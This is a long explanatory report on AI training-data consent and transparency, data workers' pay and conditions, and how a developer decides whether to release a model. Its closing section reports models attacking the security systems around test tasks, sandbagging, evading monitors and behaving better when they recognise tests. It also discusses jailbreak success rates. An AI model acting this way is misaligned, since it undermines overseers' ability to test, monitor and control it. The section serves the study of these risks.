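Compliant crawlers check a site's robots.txt file before collecting anything, but the file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. It also covers only the site it is on, so a novelist can't use it to protect a book that a pirate has posted elsewhere. To block specific crawlers, site owners have to know each one's name, and blocking a crawler doesn't remove the pages it has already collected.

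A publisher that opts out can also lose readers. If a company uses the same crawler for search and for training, a site that blocks it disappears from the search results too. OpenAI therefore uses separate crawlers, and Google lets sites refuse training for its Gemini models by blocking a separate name, Google-Extended. Newer signals let publishers specify which uses they permit. In 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, introduced one that lets sites allow search but refuse training. Really Simple Licensing, a format backed by publishers, also lets them set a price. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the robots.txt standard, began drafting a common vocabulary, also in 2025. Until crawler operators agree on one, a publisher may have to express the same refusal in several formats.

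Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt and other established signals, respect paywalls and exclude sites known for piracy. A refusal written in ordinary language may not count as a valid opt-out. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court held that a photo agency's written ban was not machine-readable with 2021 technology. Today's models can read such a ban, so their developers have little excuse for ignoring it.

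### Conversations, synthetic data and distillation

Conversations with users are valuable training data because they show what people ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic both list user data among their sources, subject to opt-outs, according to Goodwin (2026). A minimal standard allows a company to train on conversations by default and put the opt-out in a settings menu, while a more demanding one requires it to let users choose before their first conversation, with no penalty for refusing. Neither standard protects third parties. If a user pastes in a friend's medical letter, the company may train on it without the friend's consent.

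Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. It can raise ownership problems, because a model trained on pirated books may reproduce passages from them. A developer should therefore record which model generated the data and what material that model was given.

Distilling another company's model in this way may break that company's terms. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about whether the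 companies had permission and how they got access.

American developers are in an awkward position when they claim that they may train on books without permission but restrict who may train on their models' outputs. The two positions are legally compatible, because the first concerns copyright and the second concerns a contract that customers accept. But many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, and a developer that expects others to respect its terms should respect theirs.

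### Removing unlawful and personal material

In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following August. Developers can find known images of this kind by checking a dataset against lists of digital fingerprints that child-protection organisations maintain. These lists do not cover new images, so developers also need a classifier and people to check its results.

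Personal information is harder to filter because some of it belongs in a model. A chatbot should be able to name the prime minister but doesn't need a private person's phone number. Anthropic's disclosure, as summarised in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, describes personal information as a by-product of web collection and mentions measures to reduce how much of it appears in answers. Removing it before training is safer, since users may get past a restriction on answers, but even a filter that catches 99 per cent of 10 million phone numbers leaves 100,000 in the data.

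### What companies have to publish

California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require a public account of training data.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including sources, copyright, personal information and synthetic data | Three sections: general information, data sources, and processing (including opt-outs and illegal content) |
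| Websites | No list of individual sites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Enforcement | No penalty in the text, but probably through unfair-competition law | Fines possible since August 2026 |

xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI has appealed. Its rivals' disclosures suggest that the law requires few secrets. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets.

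Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla have graded the European summaries against 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The running list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now has 80, and the lab has graded 64 of them. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase. The lab couldn't find summaries for another 46 models that need one, according to its preliminary analysis.

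| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The researchers graded the documents by their own standard of usefulness, which is stricter than the legal requirement. The top-graded projects also have an easier task, because they set out to use open data and have fewer commercial secrets. But size alone doesn't explain the grades, since Nvidia got a B for transparency with its Nemotron 3 models.

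### Why an author still can't find out

A company can follow both the Californian and European laws without a novelist being able to find out whether it trained on her book. From the Californian disclosure she learns that the data may include copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection of text. In the European summary she can look for websites that host her book. But if the company crawled ten million domains, it has to list only one million, and a small pirate site could easily be among the other nine million. Even if the site is listed, the crawler may have missed her book, or a filter may have removed it.

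*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this a specification gap, meaning that the required disclosures don't match their purpose. The EU summary is supposed to help people enforce their rights. Mondaq reports that the Commission won't audit the underlying content itself, though it can act on complaints. The novelist would have trouble writing a convincing complaint without the undisclosed information.

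A search tool would solve most of this. A rights holder would enter a title, an ISBN or a web address, and the company would check it against an index of its training data. Companies object that competitors could use such a tool to reconstruct a valuable dataset, one query at a time. Limiting the number of searches and requiring proof of ownership would make that much harder. Cost is a weaker objection, at least for books, because lawyers managed to produce the list of 482,460 works that the Bartz settlement needed.

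The stronger reason for companies' reluctance is liability. As Orr notes, copyright lawsuits have encouraged secrecy about training data, since a developer that confirms it used a book gives the author evidence for a claim. Voluntary search tools are therefore unlikely while the law on training is unsettled. Legislators could require them, or let an independent auditor check whether a work was used.

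### Complaints and removal from a trained model

A company can delete a file from a dataset in seconds, but it can't remove the file's influence from a trained model as easily. Training adjusts the same weights for every document, so no particular weights hold one novel. The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the novel. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 300 million of the 40 trillion tokens in the earlier example, but repeating that training run to remove it would cost about $108 million, assuming 40,000 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour.

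Researchers have developed "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. The results are fragile. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models retained about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and that this rose to 83 per cent after quantisation, a routine way of compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely. This suggests that unlearning had hidden much of the information rather than removed it.

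Regulators can still require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model over one book would be disproportionate, but the threat is reasonable for a company that knowingly trained on illegal material. For ordinary complaints, a fair standard would require the company to block the work from its outputs within days, remove it from the dataset and leave it out of the next model. The company should also tell the complainant that these steps do not remove the work's influence from the current model.

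### Consent and payment

One argument for requiring consent is that authors took the risk of writing the books, while developers chose to use them and expect to profit. An opt-out reverses the usual burden of seeking permission, because millions of people have to find and refuse every company, often after the companies have copied their work. Publishers have also shown that a licensing market exists. In 2024 HarperCollins offered to license some non-fiction titles to an AI company for three years at $5,000 per title, split equally with the author. Unlicensed training could destroy that market before it develops.

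Developers and their supporters reply that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, style or ideas that a model learns from it. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The cost supports the second point, since the example dataset is equivalent to about 300 million novels and would cost $1.5 trillion to license at HarperCollins' rate. Only the richest companies could afford even a fraction of that, so a strict licensing rule might entrench them.

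But most web pages aren't worth as much as a book, and a company doesn't have to negotiate with each owner. A collecting society, like those that pay songwriters for radio play, could charge developers a share of revenue. At 1 per cent, a company earning $20 billion a year would pay $200 million. Spread evenly over the example dataset, that is about 65 cents for each novel's worth of text, which most novelists would find insulting. Weighting the payments towards books and journalism would give their authors more, but somebody would have to decide what each kind of writing is worth.

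Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a developer can train useful models while relying on open data or respecting opt-outs, though neither has built a frontier model. A reasonable standard for frontier developers today would be to buy or license books and journalism, obey every clear refusal, and set money aside in case the courts require payment for the rest. Those payments would be expensive if the courts side with authors, but probably less so than a second settlement like Anthropic's.

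## Pay and conditions for the people who produce and review training data

Developers copy and license existing work for training data, but they also need to pay people to write new material, label collected data and judge what their models produce. Most of these data workers are hired through contractors, often for short projects, so a developer can know what it paid for the data without knowing what the workers earned.

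### What data workers do

Some data workers read and label text of the kind developers don't want chatbots to produce. In late 2021 OpenAI was building a classifier to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in text. The classifier had to learn from labelled examples, so OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya read them and sorted them into categories. Other data workers, known as raters, compare chatbot answers or check whether a model followed its instructions.

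The best-paid work now resembles setting an exam. Developers can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement automatically as they can code, so they pay professionals to write a realistic request, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for marking other answers. The training software can then reward a model for meeting the criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data, in which several hundred people did this work and each task took hours.

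Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms like Mercor recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will get or how long the project will last. Many recruits also have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates in a very bad job market.

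### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose a developer orders 50,000 rated answers from a contractor. The contractor recruits workers through its own online platform, as Scale AI does with Outlier, or through a staffing firm. The platform tests applicants, assigns tasks, tracks workers' speed and pays them, usually as independent contractors rather than employees. The developer checks the quality of the answers and the delivery date, but nobody is required to show it records of what the workers were paid.

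Workers often know just as little about the developer. The 凤凰网 report follows a woman it calls Katya, who had lost marketing work to AI and took a job on a Mercor project. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software, but managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat, but she could hardly have complained to the developer because she didn't know which one it was.

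Even when a developer is publicly known to be the client, it can say that its contractor is responsible for working conditions. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that those companies, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. That is a normal legal position, but it leaves Google answerable only for its choice of supplier, even though Google has the most money and the most influence over deadlines.

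### The evidence from Kenya

The best-documented case is still Sama's work for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

| | Documents and workers | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
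| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The disagreement about the number of passages matters because it affects how long a worker has for each one. A worker who takes no breaks has just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which takes an ordinary reader about four minutes, so the higher quota would have been impossible on a day with many long ones. An auditor with the task logs could settle the question quickly.

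The two accounts of pay overlap, and even Sama's lowest figure is below $1.52 an hour, then the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. Business Today Kenya reports that Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate and one of the labellers, later told CBS that the pay was less than $2 an hour before tax.

OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which workers took home between 11 and 16 per cent. Sama said the rate also covered buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Some of that is surely fair, but a generous price from the developer is not evidence that workers earn a decent wage. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. By its own account, it relied on its understanding that one-to-one counselling was available.

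In February 2022 Sama, which was already labelling text for OpenAI, collected 1,400 violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI pilot. A billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the text labellers moved to other projects and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content that had supplemented their basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

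Sama also moderated content for Facebook in Nairobi. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's earlier reporting on that work with prompting a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a vote by workers to unionise. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that they could hear moderators' claims against it. The ruling suggests that hiring through a contractor may not keep an American company out of a Kenyan court, though it didn't decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone.

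### The evidence from the United States and Europe

Some data workers in rich countries are also poorly paid. The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. The sample is small, and a union survey probably attracts people with grievances, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. They do show that such conditions exist in the supply chains of rich American companies.

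In the same survey, about 87 per cent of respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. These answers are consistent with the concern that hurried reviewers weaken a model's safeguards, but they are workers' own judgements, and nobody has published a measurement of how much safer a model becomes when its reviewers have more time.

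Several disputes have reached the courts, mostly over whether data workers are employees. California presumes they are unless the company proves that a worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, an employment law firm that represents workers, describes a class action against Scale AI. The complaint alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

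Mercor faces a similar claim in Texas, filed in May 2026, and has asked the judge to send it to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private, so if Mercor succeeds, outsiders will probably learn much less about its practices than they would from a trial. Contractors have also sued Mercor over a data breach in March 2026 that allegedly exposed sensitive personal information, HR Dive reports.

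Platforms hold a lot of such information because they monitor people working at home. In October 2026 the privacy group Noyb filed complaints in Europe about how Outlier tracks its workers, who number 900,000 according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026).

### What an hour of work really pays

Two-thirds of the workers in the American survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Even an accurate hourly rate can therefore mislead, because it may not count unpaid waiting time.

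Suppose a platform pays $20 an hour. A worker sits at her desk for eight hours, of which she spends one on an unpaid qualification test and one waiting. She is paid for the other six and earns $120, which comes to $15 for each hour she worked. In general,

effective pay = *r*(1 − *u*)

where *r* is the advertised rate and *u* is the share of working time that is unpaid, here a quarter. Unpaid time can reach 40 per cent of working time on gig platforms, according to Subasinghe, in *Making Gig Work Pay*, an article by the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation. At that share, $20 an hour becomes $12. The figure is for platform work in general, including driving and delivery, and it may be lower for data work.

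For a worker with the survey's median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower effective pay from $15 an hour to about $13.60, and eight would lower it to about $11.75. Software, workspace rent and the extra taxes that independent contractors pay would reduce it further.

The platform in the example could bring effective pay back to $20 by raising its rate to $26.67 or by paying for all eight hours. Paying for all the hours is better because it gives the platform a reason to keep tests short and to avoid signing up more people than it has tasks for. People could then log in, do nothing and collect money, but platforms could deal with this by scheduling shifts and paying for waiting only within them.

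### The standards on offer

Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profits that includes OpenAI, has written the most practical guidance for developers. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) call for paying at least the local living wage, counting both the time a task takes and "other associated activities". They also ask developers to run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give clear instructions and keep a channel open for questions. The coalition's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) turns these recommendations into questions for a contractor, such as whether it has timed the work and whether that time includes reading the instructions. Google DeepMind has adopted the guidelines throughout the organisation, according to Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers*. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a developer can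 say it follows them without publishing what workers are paid.

Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute, independently rates digital labour platforms. It scores them out of ten on fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and awards a point only if it finds evidence that the platform meets the requirement. A low score can therefore mean that conditions are bad or that the company wouldn't supply documents. The ratings can help a developer choose a supplier, but they don't name the developer.

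Workers' organisations rely less on the buyer's good intentions. The American survey calls on AI companies and their contractors to respect workers' right to organise and bargain, without the threat of non-disclosure agreements. Organising would help with problems that a fixed standard doesn't cover, such as a new quota, which workers notice long before an auditor does. Organising is hard when colleagues live in different countries and have never met, and when a platform can stop sending tasks to anyone who complains.

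The only one of these standards that could become law is Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The organisation's members adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports. The text, ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), applies to platform workers whether or not they are employees. Among other things, countries that ratify it must:

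- see that platforms give workers clear information about pay and deductions
- give workers access to a written explanation of automated decisions that harm them, and a review if a platform suspends their account or withholds money
- protect workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe is a serious and imminent danger to their health
- take steps to classify workers correctly as employees or self-employed.

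The Convention's rule on pay is weaker, because it guarantees the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship and asks governments to "give consideration" to the rest. Subasinghe acknowledges that the Convention doesn't directly address waiting time, but argues that older conventions already entitle employees to pay for time at an employer's disposal.

It may also miss much of the AI supply chain. Governments must divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, but they need not give any to the client, in this case the developer. A "digital labour platform" must organise work through automated decision-making systems, so an office like Sama's, where managers assign the work, might fall outside the definition.

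No country appears to have ratified the Convention yet. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Because the Convention comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, it can't bind anyone before June 2027.

Developers' safety commitments do little to protect data workers. None of the harms that trigger the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concerns the treatment of workers, and the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments do not address it either. The Dumfries House Principles call for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, but a data worker could not use that phrase to claim pay.

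### What a developer would have to do

A developer can't supervise every shift, but it writes the contract and can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't accept its terms.

| Measure | What the contract should require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | At least the local living wage for every hour of work, including tests, instructions and waiting | Payslips compared with log-in records |
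| Limits on exposure | A daily maximum for violent or sexual material, and a right to refuse it without losing pay | Task logs showing the type of material |
| Counselling | Free individual sessions in paid time, continuing for at least a year after the project | Number of sessions requested and held, reported by the therapists |
| Complaints | A contact outside the contractor, and an exception for complaints in every non-disclosure agreement | Published numbers of complaints and outcomes |
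| Supplier list | Permission for the developer to name every contractor and subcontractor, with the country | A public list that workers can check |
| Audits | Unannounced visits, and interviews with workers whom the auditor chooses | A published summary, including failures |

The right to refuse disturbing material is hard to guarantee when part of a worker's pay depends on accepting it. At Sama, the explicit-content bonus made up about 29 per cent of a junior labeller's pay before commission, so anyone who moved to other work took a large pay cut. OpenAI had understood that workers could opt out without penalty. A developer that wants to ensure this should have the contractor keep paying the bonus for some months after a worker opts out, or include it in basic pay from the start.

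Counselling has to continue after the project ends because some people develop symptoms of trauma months after viewing disturbing material. It should also be confidential, since few people will tell a therapist that they can't cope if they think their manager will hear about it.

Publishing a list of suppliers would cost AI developers almost nothing. Nike began publishing the names of its factories in 2005, after years of criticism over working conditions, and many other clothing companies followed. An annual list of companies and countries would reveal very little about which model a supplier had worked on, although developers might object that it would reveal their plans to competitors. Katya could at least have learned from such a list which developers used Mercor.

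When an audit finds underpayment, the developer should first make sure the workers get the money they are owed, if necessary by paying them directly and recovering the money from the contractor. Much of the harm from cancelling a contract falls on the workers, as it did at Sama. If the developer or the contractor ends a project early, each worker should get notice or a few weeks' pay instead. These terms would cover contractors' staff, who may not have the protections a developer gives its own employees.

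### Cost, local wages and jobs moving elsewhere

Companies that pay lawyers $400 an hour can afford to pay low-wage data workers more, although cost is their most obvious objection. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, which would cover 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Giving the workers $3 more for each of those hours would have cost $48,000 before taxes and overheads, a year before OpenAI held talks that valued it at $29 billion. On a project of a million hours, an extra $5 an hour would cost $5 million, about 5 per cent of the $108 million in chip time for the training run in the earlier example. Current pay doesn't reflect how hard or harmful the work is. Experts are paid well because their skills are scarce, and people who review abuse are paid little because many people need the job.

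The objection that pay should reflect local wages is stronger. A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and a contractor that paid Californian wages in Kenya might draw nurses and teachers away from their jobs. For this reason, Partnership on AI bases its minimum pay on the local living wage. But the argument applies only to pay. Limits on exposure to disturbing material and access to counselling shouldn't depend on where workers live, because reading a description of child abuse does the same damage in either city.

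Some workers also value the freedom to choose their hours and fear losing it if they become employees. Platforms make the same argument out of self-interest. But a pay floor doesn't depend on employee status. Subasinghe points out that Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia have extended pay protections to platform workers who aren't employees.

If one country raises its standards alone, a contractor can move the next project somewhere cheaper. A developer can prevent this more easily than a government can, because its contract terms can apply wherever the work is done. Living wages differ between countries, so a contractor would still save something by moving, but not by leaving out counselling or pay for waiting time. A developer that raises its standards alone also gives its rivals a small cost advantage. Higher standards could also lead developers to automate the work sooner.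 That would be welcome for reading descriptions of abuse, provided that the people who lose the work get notice and some money to live on while they look for another job.

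## Deciding whether a model may be released

After post-training, a developer has a candidate model and must decide who may use it, starting with its own staff. A careful company goes through roughly these steps:

1. Test the model for dangerous abilities, with its safeguards switched off.
2. Test how it behaves when nobody asks it to do anything dangerous.
3. Attack the safeguards.
4. Let outsiders repeat some of the tests and add their own.
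5. Write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Put that argument to someone with the power to refuse.
7. Publish a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards.
8. Open access in stages, checking for problems before each new one.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case because the model was dangerous enough to delay and OpenAI explained much of its reasoning publicly.

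### Testing for dangerous abilities

In early August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

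OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known flaws into attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

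Working attacks like these prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that developers commonly promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is hard if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

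### What a clean result proves

A model with dangerous abilities may still be safe to release if it doesn't use them unprompted and refuses to use them for criminals. OpenAI tested the first condition with honeypots, traps that offer a model a chance to misbehave. It used the hardest tasks from the hacking test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and let the models either solve each task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, attacked the security systems in 56 per cent of tests, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did.

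How reassuring "never" is depends on the number of trials. Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so 0.3 per cent is the 95 per cent upper limit. A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

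| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true number of failures may be zero, but a company that has run only 1,000 trials can't distinguish zero from 30,000. Thirty thousand rude answers may be tolerable, but even the ten failures in the last row are far too many if each is an attack on a hospital's computers.

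These limits also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of 20 prompts may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, for which the limit is 14 per cent.

OpenAI has partly solved the problem of making tests realistic. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, researchers used this method to record predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, which they later compared with what happened (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Across several models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Other companies should copy this method, because few safety tests let anyone check later whether the tester was right.

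The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and even that rate would mean 50 failures in ten million uses. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a run of a million. To find rare and severe failures, a company has to use people and programs that try to provoke them, though this can't measure how common the failures are.

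### When the model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate its failure rate however many trials they run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.1 per cent.

Schoen, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect in an experiment quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to recognising tests, the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Random changes to the model had a much smaller effect, which suggests that its ordinary test results had made it look somewhat better aligned than it was.

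More realistic tests are harder to recognise. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, but almost 100 per cent of some traditional tests. Simulation is therefore more trustworthy than those traditional tests for assessing everyday behaviour, but it is less useful for situations that no real user has yet created, such as a chance for the model to steal its own weights.

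GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, although the two scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, but the same score is weaker evidence of alignment from a model that is better at spotting tests.

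### Attacking the safeguards

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would have been over 99 per cent.

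A company therefore needs other safeguards in case the model fails to refuse. OpenAI uses classifiers to detect abuse, has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, and looks for misuse afterwards. Testers should attack these safeguards together as well as separately, since a trick that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which a less careful rival can avoid. Monitors also interrupt innocent people. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks would cause 10,000 needless interruptions in ten million such tasks. OpenAI warned users to expect some of these, even in work unrelated to security. Complaints from annoyed customers may tempt a company to loosen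 its monitor, so it should repeat the safeguard tests whenever it does.

Outside testers are also useful because they think of different attacks, but they need enough access and time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing.

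Outsiders usually lack the private conversations that make OpenAI's simulation realistic. When OpenAI used a public collection of 100,000 conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside group could still detect a large change in behaviour with that error, so it could run a rougher version of this test without seeing any customer's data.

### The argument and the decision

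Developers then have to turn the test results into an argument about risk. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

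OpenAI's published argument for releasing Astra covers two routes to harm: criminals might use the model, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. For each route, OpenAI listed its safeguards and some test results, and it concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The structure is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently". The argument would be stronger if OpenAI stated the largest remaining risk it accepts and which new finding would make it withdraw the model.

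Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisory group, which examines the evidence most closely, therefore can't stop a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August while it was deciding about Astra. A notice period for amendments would keep looser rules from applying to a model already awaiting a decision.

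OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release. The summary acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Readers can learn a lot about a system card from whether it includes findings like these, which could hurt sales.

### Choosing who gets access

A company has more choices than releasing a model to everyone or cancelling it.

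| Choice | Who can use the model | What the company can do about a fault | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release on its own servers | Any customer | Add filters or withdraw the model | Many failures before anybody notices |
| Restricted access | Approved users | Cut off a user or close the programme | Approving the wrong people |
| Internal deployment only | Staff | Shut the model down, if they notice | A powerful model with privileged access and little outside scrutiny |
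| Downloadable weights | Anyone, permanently | Warn users and publish a better version | Users remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |

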